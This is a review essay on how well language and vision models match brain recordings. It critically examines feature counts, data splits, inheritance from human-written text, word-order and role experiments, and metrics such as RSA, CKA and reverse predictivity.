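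Suppose each feature has a correlation of 0.05 with a voxel's response, and the features are uncorrelated with one another. The share of variance they explain together is the sum of their squared correlations. Ten features explain 10 × 0.0025 = 2.5% of the variance, a correlation of 0.16, and a hundred explain 25%, a correlation of 0.5. With enough data this improvement carries over to held-out text, although no single feature has become more brain-like. In practice the gains are smaller and eventually stop, because real features are correlated with one another and the regression starts to fit noise when there is too little data.

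Even a network with random weights can supply useful features, because its activations depend on which words it has just received and in what order. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) measured this effect in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size. They first tested 25 trained models with up to 66 billion parameters, whose vectors had 768 to 9,216 numbers. Larger models did better on three of five datasets: the fMRI passages and two sets of reading times.

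Lin and colleagues then tested the Pythia models and found that untrained versions also improved with size on four of the five datasets. The advantage of trained over untrained models shrank significantly as size increased in 14 of 20 comparisons. It fell to about zero at a few billion parameters on three datasets, including both fMRI datasets. They conclude that larger models do better mainly because they provide more features.

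The way they split the data may exaggerate this effect. For the passages they followed the 2021 procedure, and for the fMRI stories they distributed 30-second chunks between the training and test sets, so many test chunks probably had neighbours in the training set. In the stricter test by AlKhamissi and colleagues, scores fell more for untrained models than for trained ones. If large untrained networks benefit especially from neighbouring samples, subtracting their scores makes training look less useful than it is. Repeating the comparison with contiguous splits would show how much of the effect comes from the way the data were split.

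AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for the number of features differently, by using a language localizer to choose 128 units from each Pythia model. With this control, the average brain score fell as models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. A fixed number of units could put large models at a disadvantage if they spread the same information over more units, but using 1,024 or 4,096 units hardly changed the ranking.

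*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) compared base models from three families with fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. In the Qwen family, the models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters had the same brain score, while the 1.5-billion model scored 0.073 lower on a scale where 1 is the noise ceiling (p = 0.004). The study did not equalise the number of features across models. Extra features should have favoured the 14-billion model, so they can't explain the plateau, though they could explain part of the 1.5-billion model's lower score. The study also gave each model only 20 words of context, which may have prevented the largest ones from showing an advantage on longer stretches of story.

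They also compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely or setting the smallest ones to zero. Setting half the weights of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero lowered its brain score only from 0.92 to 0.91. Compression often harmed performance on tests of syntax, word forms and discourse but left brain scores almost unchanged. Models with about 1 billion parameters did well on the language tests but had low brain scores. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that grammatical ability drives brain scores.

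Surprisal avoids the problem of differing feature counts, because every model provides one number per word. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that surprisal from larger models fitted fMRI responses to stories significantly worse, with a similar but non-significant trend for the reading passages. As models grow and their predictions improve, their probabilities therefore seem to become less human-like. But surprisal comes from a model's final output, so the representations in larger models' middle layers could still fit the brain equally well.

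## Human text as a shared cause

Nearly all the language models in these comparisons learned from text that people wrote, whatever their size or training objective. Text reflects how its writers think, because they choose what to mention and their brains put the sentences together. A model that fits the text closely may pick up some of the structure of that thinking and so resemble a brain. The resemblance would then be inherited from people, whereas the convergence argument requires models to develop it independently.

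This objection has two versions. In the authorship version, text has its structure because human brains produced it, so a model of text is indirectly a model of its authors. A match with the brain would then be no evidence about what other intelligent systems would develop. In the shared-world version, brains and texts are alike because both reflect the same facts, such as that dogs bark and stones sink. A match would then show that systems which learn about the same world come to represent it in similar ways, but the similarity would not be due to next-token prediction in particular.

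### What text can pass on

The best reply is that text constrains only a model's outputs. Web pages don't record which neurons their writers used, and many internal organisations could produce the same probabilities. A network could handle grammar and buoyancy with one mixed population of neurons and still write correct sentences about floating corks. Han and colleagues find largely separate neurons for the two, and the model can't have copied that arrangement from the text.

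A model could still acquire brain-like organisation indirectly, through its training text. A sentence about physics can be grammatical and false, or ungrammatical and true, so grammar and physics vary fairly independently in text. A model that processes them separately may have less to learn. If they vary independently because different brain networks produce them, the model could recover a division that originated in the writers' brains.

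*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily models pick up patterns from the text they are trained on. Earlier researchers had found that the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on in language models contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and took this as a sign that the models had learned something about the structure of numbers. Fu and colleagues found the same patterns in every model they examined, including static word embeddings, and in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

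Fewer models grouped numbers by their last digit than showed repeating patterns, though the grouping is more useful because it lets a linear classifier read the digit from the vectors. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens. Transformers and two newer recurrent designs learned the grouping, but the classifier stayed near chance on an LSTM whose repeating patterns were just as prominent. The grouping also depended on the data, since breaking the link between numbers and the words around them cut the classifier's score by about two-thirds but hardly changed the patterns.

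Models can therefore share a trait merely because their training data contain it, which supports the objection. But the reply also has support, because the same data did not produce the same internal organisation in every network. The grouping also appeared in networks that learned only nine-digit addition, so it doesn't require human prose, although decimal notation is a human choice too.

### Protein sequences and satellite images

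A more direct test is to train a model on something other than human text. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* compares text models to three transformers trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, as BERT fills in hidden words. On fMRI recordings of six people reading 243 sentences, the protein models scored at most 3% of the noise ceiling, compared with 23% for the weakest text model.

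The result shows that how well a transformer with this objective matches the brain depends on its training data, but it doesn't show which property of the text matters. Protein models have a vocabulary of only a few dozen symbols, and the paper doesn't explain how English sentences were encoded for them. If most words reach such a model as arbitrary letters or unknown symbols, it can't distinguish the sentences by meaning, and it would score badly even if its training had given it a brain-like organisation.

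The data split may also have widened the gap. The sentences come from the passage recordings of the 2021 study, and the paper mentions five 80/20 splits but not whether sentences from the same passage stayed together. If they didn't, only the text models could exploit the shared topic of neighbouring sentences. The comparison also doesn't test next-token prediction, because all its models fill in hidden tokens.

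*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026) avoids the reading problem by studying vision. The researchers trained three copies of a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, all with the same size and objective. Each copy learned from 10 million images, one from everyday photographs, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. The researchers then compared the models with fMRI and MEG recordings of people looking at ordinary scenes and objects.

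Training raised the brain scores of all three models, so part of the match comes from features common to very different images. But the model trained on everyday photographs scored highest in every brain region tested, from the primary visual cortex to the frontal lobe. All three had the same training objective, so the match also depended on the training images. This fits the shared-world version, since cameras record light rather than the output of a brain, though people choose what to photograph.

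The test pictures were also everyday photographs, which may have favoured the model trained on similar ones. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest recording people's responses to other kinds of image. Still, the result agrees with earlier findings in vision research that training data mattered more than the objective, cited in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026).

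### Predicting responses to pictures from text

If the world is the shared cause, a model that has only read text should match brain activity in people who are looking at something. Several studies test this with the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of fMRI recordings of people viewing thousands of photographs. Researchers give a language model a caption for each photograph and use the model's activations to predict the viewers' brain responses. According to *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, the match is close enough to reconstruct accurate captions from brain activity.

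Bavaresco and colleagues tested how well combinations of six kinds of caption and five text-only models predicted activity in brain areas selective for faces, bodies and places. The best combinations did almost as well as vision models. Short captions written by crowdworkers gave the least accurate predictions, and captions written by AI models gave more accurate ones. Models fine-tuned to represent the meaning of whole sentences did better than GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, so next-token prediction alone didn't produce the best match.

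In these studies, the language model receives a caption such as "A train coming down the tracks", written by a person or a vision model that has already identified the train in the picture. The match between the language model and brain activity may mean only that the caption and the brain activity concern the same objects. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) supports this reading by describing a 2025 finding that the predictions of brain activity depend almost entirely on nouns. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* instead attributes the match to the way language models combine information beyond single words. If nouns are enough, a list of the objects in the picture would predict brain activity nearly as well as a language model does, and there would be little convergence to explain.

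*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on animals without language. Four people and six macaques saw the same 1,000 photographs, and the text-only models received human-written captions. The table shows the average brain scores.

| Area | Vision models | Text-only models |
|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque high-level visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 |
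| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Macaque early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

Text-only models predicted high-level visual cortex about equally well in humans and macaques. Models that predicted the human data better also tended to predict the macaque data better (a rank correlation of 0.64). The low scores in early visual cortex suggest that the models didn't succeed merely by providing a large number of features.

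Macaques don't read or write, so language can't have shaped their visual cortex. Conwell and colleagues conclude that the match comes from the structure of the visual world, which people's descriptions reflect. This is some of the best evidence for the shared-world version, but it doesn't rule out the authorship version. People and macaques inherited similar visual systems from a common ancestor, and people rely on theirs when they write about what they see. Text could therefore reflect how primates divide up a scene. An animal with a much more distantly related visual system, such as an octopus, would be a stricter test.

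However, Conwell and colleagues cite work in which the match between language models and visual cortex did not extend to descriptions of events that unfold over time, or to more abstract features of an image.

*Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) made the reverse comparison, using vision models' activations for photographs to predict activity in the language areas of people reading the captions. The vision models did only slightly worse than language models. Much of what language models share with these areas may therefore concern the scene a sentence describes rather than its wording.

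### Regions that represent concepts

In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for brain areas that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. Seventeen people saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", as a word in a sentence, as a word surrounded by related words, and as a labelled picture. A voxel counted as consistent if the concepts that activated it strongly in one format also did so in the others.

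Across 360 brain areas, models predicted responses better where consistency was higher, with a correlation of 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures. In a region involved in vision, prediction was better in voxels with higher consistency but was unrelated to how strongly a voxel responded to language. The models therefore seem to contain some of the same information about concepts as areas outside the language network.

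For text-only models, however, all of this evidence comes from people reading. The picture results come only from models that also process images. The concept word appeared next to every picture, and participants were told to think about its meaning. A voxel could therefore respond consistently because people read the same word each time. Pictures without labels would give better evidence that these areas represent concepts independently of language.

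### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a general form of the shared-world idea. It explains the growing similarity between capable models by treating images and texts as partial views of one underlying reality. López-Cardona and colleagues treat brain activity as another such view. On this account, better language models should resemble brains more closely because both reflect that reality, not because people wrote the models' training data.

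The original evidence was that more capable language models represented texts more as vision models represented the matching images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models. They identified two ways in which larger models can appear more similar than they are:

- **Width.** Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two systems by how similar they make every pair of inputs. When the activation vectors are long and the inputs few, unrelated systems also get a high score. By the researchers' reasoning, two sets of random vectors with 1,024 numbers each would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs, and vectors four times as long would score about 0.8.
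- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models offer more pairs, so the highest score will tend to be higher by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which text went with which image and recalculated the final score, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the real score s:

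s_calibrated = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

τ is the threshold that only about 5% of scores from shuffled data exceed. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. But the correlation stayed at about 0.85 for another measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Chance overlap on this measure is about 1%, however long the vectors are. More capable language models therefore match vision models more closely in which items are near each other, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

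*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the trend with performance as limited to nearest-neighbour overlap. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis can't be true or false until its supporters say what they are comparing and which differences don't count. It adds that two models may agree on one set of inputs and differ on another.

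The source of the surviving agreement is still unclear. People wrote the test texts, and Conwell and colleagues suggest that vision and language models may agree because their training data overlap on the internet.

### Six hundred and thirty models

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, tested whether better models are also more like the brain. They compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with brain recordings from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received one human-written caption for each. The researchers calculated CKA between each model and 180 cortical areas, using layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, and averaged the scores for the nine highest-scoring areas.

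Language models that did better on a set of benchmarks had higher alignment with the brain (r = 0.89). For vision models, alignment correlated with image classification accuracy at r = 0.53. Shen and colleagues interpret this as convergent evolution driven by task demands.

The participants saw pictures and never read the captions, so the stronger correlation doesn't concern language processing in the brain. Shen and colleagues accept in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that the language result reflects visual meaning. The language models also receive a human observer's summary of each scene through the captions, which is the kind of inheritance the objection is about.

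The prompt could also contribute to the correlation. The researchers prompted the model to consider the image that the caption described and took the activations at the last token, where a better model may collect more of the caption's content. Many of the 36 models also belong to a few families, such as Qwen and Llama, and some are fine-tuned versions of others, so they aren't 36 independent cases.

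Model size could also explain part of the correlation between performance and alignment. In their conference slides, Shen and colleagues report that the correlations fall well below the headline figures, to 0.54 for language models and 0.31 for vision models, after controlling for the number of parameters. Performance then accounts for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in alignment that size leaves unexplained among language models, and about 10% among vision models.

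The 2025 version uses CKA without the correction for width. The resulting bias should be small if the researchers computed each score from all of the nearly 25,000 responses per person, and larger if they used smaller batches. Depth bias is less of a concern because they chose the layers in advance.

Shen and colleagues also followed models through training. In the Pythia language models, alignment levelled off after about 10% of training, while performance on two benchmarks was still improving. In the 2025 version, they suggested that brain-like representations might be a "necessary stepping stone" to higher performance. They later added Granger tests, which check whether one quantity's past values help forecast another. Alignment helped forecast performance in nine of ten cases, while performance helped forecast alignment in three.

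AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar early plateau in the same family of models, so the timing is plausible. But anything a model learns early can help predict what it learns later, even if neither causes the other. The 2026 abstract more cautiously calls brain-like representations an early-emerging "correlate of learning". To show they are necessary, researchers would have to prevent them from developing and see whether performance suffers.

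The study can't distinguish inheritance from independent convergence, because all the language models were trained on human text. Adding more models of the same kind would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but wouldn't separate the two explanations.

### Separating the objective from the data

Pasquiou and colleagues varied the training objective using the same text, while the DINOv3 study varied the images under the same objective. An experiment to separate the effects of training data and objective would have to vary both, using networks with the same architecture and size.

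The difficulty is finding readable text that no human brain produced. One option is to simulate a small world of objects and characters and have a program describe what happens in it. Its programmers would still choose the vocabulary and grammar, so this would reduce human authorship without removing it. Researchers could then train networks on three kinds of text:

- descriptions of the simulated events written by people
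- the program's descriptions of the same events
- the program's descriptions with the nouns and verbs swapped at random, so that they remain grammatical but no longer describe the world

For each kind of text, one network would learn to predict the next token and another would learn a different task, such as judging whether two descriptions refer to the same event. All the networks would use the same vocabulary, which avoids the problem with the protein models. People would then read new sentences in a scanner, and the researchers would hold out whole topics when calculating brain scores.

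| Which networks match the brain well | Most likely source of the match |
|---|---|
| Those trained on human descriptions, with either objective | The authors' brains |
| Those trained on human or program descriptions, but not on swapped words, with either objective | The shared world |
| Those trained to predict the next token, on any of the texts | The objective |

The result would probably reflect a mixture of factors, and the design would show how much each contributes. Disabling neurons in the same networks would also show whether grammar and physical reasoning still depend on different neurons when a program wrote the training text.

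## Sentence meaning that depends on word order

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, uses such a pair to introduce an fMRI study that found a difference between brains and language models. Most of the recordings discussed so far can't reveal such a difference, because ordinary stories rarely contain two sentences that differ only in who did what to whom. A model can get a good brain score on those recordings from the words alone, without using their order.

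### Same words, different roles

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. One set starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and varies it in three main ways:

- **Modified** sentences add details, such as "begrudgingly" and "up from the basement", which change the wording more than the meaning.
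- **Substituted** sentences replace a key word, for example "brought" with "sold".
- **Swapped** sentences exchange the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment."

Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner, in most cases four times each. The researchers used RSA to compare the similarities between sentences in the brain with those in each model. They controlled for differences in sentence length and tested four main kinds of model:

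- **Word averages** are the mean of a sentence's static word embeddings. They ignore word order, so the two dog sentences get identical vectors.
- **Transformers** are represented by five models that turn a sentence into a single vector. All five had other training besides, or instead of, next-token prediction.
- **Words by role** is a hybrid model. GPT-4 labels the parts of each sentence with roles such as verb, agent (who acts) and patient (who undergoes the action). The researchers average the static embeddings within each role and compare sentences role by role.
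- **Sentence graphs** come from a parser that links each participant to the action. Two sentences are similar if their graphs share many links.

In the role model, each role that appears in both sentences scores 0.5 plus the cosine similarity of the two words that fill it, which is 1 if the words are identical. Suppose "dog" and "man" have a cosine similarity of 0.2. For the two dog sentences, the verb scores 1.5, and the agent and patient score 0.7 each. The verb has a weight of 3 and the other two roles have a weight of 2 each, so the total is 3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.7 = 7.3. Two identical sentences would get 10.5, so swapping "dog" and "man" lowers the similarity by about 30%.

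Over all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every kind of model correlated positively with the brain's language network, and transformers did no better than word averages. Most of these pairs combine sentences from different sets, so the words alone are enough to tell the two sentences apart. The models differed clearly on the 918 pairs from the same set. The table shows the correlations for those pairs and how well each model matched similarity ratings from 486 other people.

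| Model | Language network | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word averages | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Sentence graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Words by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative correlations result from the design. Swapping the cameraman and the director leaves the word average unchanged, while adding details shifts it. If the brain's response to the original is closer to its response to the detailed version than to the swapped one, word averages rank the two pairs in the wrong order. The correlation was also negative, though less strongly, for every transformer except DefSent, a model fine-tuned on dictionary definitions. Even AMRBart, which had learned to encode sentence graphs, had a negative correlation.

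Fodor and colleagues predicted before the study that the role model would beat the transformers and that the transformers would beat word averages. Both differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). But the role model's correlation was still weak (0.070), even though it was the best match of the three.

It is also unclear whether the brain data reflect roles or word positions. All the sentences are in the active voice, so the agent normally comes first, and a swap changes both the roles and the word order. One reviewer of an earlier version, *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025), pointed out that the structured models' match to the brain data was most prominent in visual cortex, which suggests that the text's appearance contributes to the match.

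The researchers therefore controlled for the similarity of responses in early visual areas. The role model's correlation stayed positive, while the transformers' correlations fell sharply. So visual appearance is unlikely to explain the whole result, but this control can't separate a word's role from its place in the sentence. Passive sentences could, because "The man was bitten by the dog" puts the man first without making him the biter.

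### What carries the match in ordinary text

In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024), Kauf and colleagues altered the sentences given to GPT-2 XL and measured how well its activations predicted brain responses to the original sentences, using the passage data from the 2021 study. For example, they swapped some neighbouring words, reversed the whole sentence, kept only its nouns, or replaced it with a paraphrase. The content words mattered most, and word order and function words such as "the" and "that" mattered much less.

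The study's data split may exaggerate this contrast. It followed the 2021 procedure, so test sentences probably had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Scrambling a sentence about beekeeping keeps the words that identify its passage, but deleting its content words removes them. Content words would therefore probably look more important than word order even if the recordings contained nothing but slow drift.

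The finding is still plausible for ordinary text, where readers can often work out the meaning without word order. Kauf and colleagues give the example "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which people usually take to mean that the daughter got the candle. They also cite evidence that the language network responds as strongly to mildly scrambled sentences as to intact ones, as long as words that belong together stay close. Their result is compatible with that of Fodor and colleagues, because if the match depends mostly on words, it should largely disappear when sentences share the same words.

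Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, looked for the particular features involved. They used Gemma 2 2B, a base model, and a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Their set had about 32,000 features, arranged from general to fine-grained. Such features are often easier to interpret than the model's original units. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences, and a regression selected the features that best predicted each voxel's response.

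In an analysis of four types of voxel, about 18 features per voxel predicted the responses nearly as well as the model's full activations. Features that the regression selected often across the language network included:

- places and scenes
- people and their actions
- emotions and relationships
- questions
- the number of tokens, which is higher when a sentence contains rare words

None of the features the researchers describe distinguishes the agent from the patient. In part of the frontal language network, adding the model's features to surprisal did not significantly improve predictions of brain activity. Features related to people predicted activity in a group of voxels outside the main language areas. In five of the eight participants, 80% of the voxels that best fitted this profile lay in an area associated with theory of mind, although the study included no localizer to confirm the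 voxels' function.

The 128 most general features predicted the language network better than all the others combined. Lepori and colleagues see this as a deeper correspondence than a brain score alone can show, because these features also capture what the model represents most broadly. But a voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, as they acknowledge, so general features may predict fMRI signals better whatever the individual neurons encode.

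The study shows that a model can predict responses to varied sentences largely from their topic, tone and difficulty. It didn't compare sentences with swapped roles, so it can't show that role information is missing from either system. The evidence for shared representations is therefore stronger for what a sentence is about than for how its parts are related.

### Models, sentence vectors or similarity measure?

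Language models can identify roles, so the mismatch must have another cause. Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to rate the similarity of each pair of sentences. Within sets, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method in the study. GPT-4 also labelled the roles for the role model, so a transformer supplied the information that made this model fit the brain better.

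One possible explanation is that the roles get lost when researchers reduce a sentence to a single vector. Suppose a model marks a noun as the agent by adding a vector **a** to it, and as the patient by adding **p**. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both, the two sentences then contain:

- "The dog bit the man": (dog + **a**) and (man + **p**)
- "The man bit the dog": (man + **a**) and (dog + **p**)

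Each noun's vector encodes its role, but in both sentences the noun vectors add up to dog + man + **a** + **p**. Averaging over tokens, as Fodor and colleagues did for Llama 3 and some other models, would completely hide the difference. Real models are unlikely to be this simple, but averaging could still hide much of what they encode.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, found that averaging isn't the whole explanation. They tested BERT and three models trained only on next-token prediction (GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Persimmon), which makes their study more relevant to that objective than the five transformers in the fMRI study. They compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with two alternatives:

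- the passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning
- the swapped version, "The author saved the lawyer", which has the opposite roles

In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the swapped version than to the passive, but people rated the passive as more similar to the original. The models' results were much the same whether the researchers averaged over tokens or used a single token that could draw on the whole sentence.

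The passive also adds the words "was" and "by", which alone could make it look less similar. Denning and colleagues therefore built a second set of 1,200 sentences with 12 grammatical structures, in which pairs with the same roles didn't consistently share fewer words. They trained a linear classifier to decide from the models' sentence vectors whether two sentences had the same roles, and tested it on structures it hadn't seen. They found only limited evidence of role information in these vectors. However, some attention heads tracked roles reliably across structures. Denning and colleagues conclude that language models can extract roles, but that roles only weakly influence their representations.

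The similarity measure matters too. Cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, so a small component has little effect on it even if it contains something crucial. Imagine that the first two numbers in a sentence vector describe the topic and details, and the third is positive or negative depending on who acts:

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
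| Roles swapped | (10, 0, −1) | 0.98 |
| Details added | (9, 4, 1) | 0.91 |

By this measure, the swapped sentence is closer to the original than the detailed one is, even though the third number identifies the roles perfectly. A reviewer of *When word order matters* made the related objection that a low RSA correlation doesn't show that transformers fail to encode sentence structure. The researchers agreed. They claim only that the geometry (the pattern of distances between sentences) differs.

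The models in the fMRI study also did not all use the same similarity measure. The role-based model's measure gives fixed weights to the verb, agent and patient, whereas the transformers used plain cosine similarity. The weights came from earlier work and were not fitted to the brain data, but the comparison still favours a model built to emphasise roles. Changing the measure for the sentence graphs, without changing the graphs themselves, also considerably lowered their match to the brain data.

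These results suggest that roles, or at least word order, are less prominent in the models' sentence vectors than in the brain's responses. The pattern appears in many models and with several ways of extracting a vector, so a poor choice of vector is unlikely to be the only cause. The size of the difference depends on the measure.

An encoding model could help settle this, because a regression can give a small component more weight. Researchers could fit the model on five of the six sets and test whether it predicts the brain's different responses to swapped sentences in the sixth. If it did, the transformers would contain the relevant information but represent it too weakly. Failure would be harder to interpret, since 90 sentences are very few for fitting thousands of features.

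### How behaviour can match when geometry differs

A model's answer depends on what its later layers extract from its activations, and the overall distances between sentences don't need to be human-like for this to work. To answer "Who was bitten?", an attention head only has to find the noun marked as the patient and pass on its identity. In the example above, a later layer could multiply the third number by 100 and ignore the other two, so that a tiny difference in the sentence vector would completely change the answer.

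This is also why the neuron experiments of Han and colleagues and the RSA results can't substitute for each other. Attribution patching estimates how much a neuron affects the answer, so it can detect a small but decisive signal that barely changes cosine similarity.

People also showed a mismatch between behaviour and geometry. Within sets, their similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain responses, although the ratings were very consistent (a reliability of 0.954). If human judgements of meaning don't match the brain data, a model's failure to match that data is poor evidence that it misunderstands the sentences.

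Fodor and colleagues suggest that the rating and scanning tasks were too different. The raters compared two sentences side by side, while a separate group read one sentence at a time in the scanner. The raters had also seen many pairs with nearly the same structure, which may have changed how they judged similarity. Testing the same people on both tasks would remove the difference in participants. Asking them in the scanner who did what to whom would show whether brain responses become more like the ratings when the task requires attention to roles.

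## How the choice of comparison metric changes the answer

The same activations can match a brain well by one measure and badly by another, as the sentences with swapped roles suggest. Two metrics can disagree even on a few made-up numbers with no noise, because each metric ignores certain differences between the systems being compared.

### Two toy examples

Suppose a brain area represents each sentence by two numbers, *a* for its topic and *b* for its tone, and a model represents it by (10*a*, *b*). Take four sentences that combine *a* = 1 or −1 with *b* = 1 or −1. Linear regression finds a perfect match, because multiplying the model's first number by 0.1 gives the brain's. RSA instead compares the distances between sentences:

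| The two sentences differ in | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tone only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Topic only | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Both | 2.8 | 20.1 |

Over the six pairs of sentences, distances in the brain area and distances in the model correlate at only about 0.50. Tone affects the distances as much as topic does in the brain area, but has little effect on them in the model.

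Which metric is better depends on the question. Regression shows that both systems contain the same information, and RSA shows that this information is more prominent in one than in the other. That difference need not affect behaviour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that RSA scores for linear networks fluctuate unpredictably as a network drifts between solutions, unless extra constraints force a unique representation. This happens whether the two networks being compared compute the same function or different ones. Linear regression has a similar limitation.

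Ordinary training can also make some features more prominent than others in a network's representations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks that learned to output two features of different difficulty. Some features drove the networks' representations more than others did, which distorted the RSA comparisons between networks. The results were similar with cosine distance.

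For the second example, suppose the brain area has ten independent features and the model has the same ten plus 990 others. With enough data, the model predicts the brain perfectly, because the regression can set the weights of the extra features to zero. In the other direction, the brain predicts ten of the model's features perfectly and the rest not at all, so it explains an average of 1% of the variance across all 1,000. RSA also gives a low score. If all the features vary equally, the squared distances in the two systems correlate at √(10 ÷ 1,000) = 0.1.

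An ordinary brain score would be 100% in both examples, even though 99% of the second model's features have no counterpart in the brain area.

### Predicting the model from the brain

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) turned the second example into a test by measuring how well neurons predict the responses of units in a vision model. They used recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that March, the study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces. Another 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

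Good models explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons' responses did not predict many of the models' units. Prediction between monkeys worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the models contain dimensions that the monkeys' brains lack. The units that could be predicted from the neurons were also better at predicting behaviour, so they are probably the more relevant part of the model.

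The comparison between monkeys shows that the method doesn't always produce an asymmetry, but that comparison alone can't show that the unpredictable units have no counterpart anywhere in the brain area. An experiment records only a small sample of neurons, and two samples of similar size should predict each other about equally well even if both miss the same features.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry. They trained an image model with an added penalty that controlled how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction in its activations to the weaker ones. They described this fall by a power law:

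λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

Here λᵢ is the share of variance along the i-th strongest direction. A larger α concentrates the variance in fewer directions. In the models with the highest α, recordings from 168 sites in macaque cortex explained 29% of the variance in the models' units, up from 12% without the penalty. Predictions the usual way, from the units to the recordings, became somewhat worse. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either one is low, rose from about 20% to 31%.

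This doesn't necessarily make the model more brain-like. If the model in the toy example dropped 950 of its 990 extra features, reverse prediction would rise from 1% to 20%, even though the model would share no more features with the brain than before. In the experiment, the scores kept improving after α passed 1, roughly the value that earlier research found in visual cortex. A simpler model can therefore get a better reverse score even if its variance is distributed less like the brain's.

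Both studies are about vision, so they don't show how large the asymmetry is for language models. It could well be large, because each layer has so many activations. But fMRI would be a poor way to measure it, because a model feature could be present in individual neurons and still be impossible to predict from voxels.

### Alignment patterns

A model can also get the same brain score in two brain areas that do different things. If one area responds to a sentence's topic and another to its tone, a model that represents both could match each area equally well. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) simulated pairs of brain areas and varied how similarly they responded to the properties of a stimulus. Brain scores and several versions of RSA did not change as that similarity varied.

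*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a model with many brain areas at once. One person's activity in the primary visual area, V1, predicts another person's V1 well and some other areas less well. The scores for how well it predicts each area form V1's alignment pattern. If a model layer resembles V1, its scores should rise and fall across areas in the same way. The table gives invented scores for three areas.

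| Source of the prediction | V1 | V4 | MST | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.50 |

Both models have the same score for V1, but only Model A has a pattern like V1's. Model B predicts everything well, which suggests that it contains many visual features and that the regression selects whichever ones fit each area.

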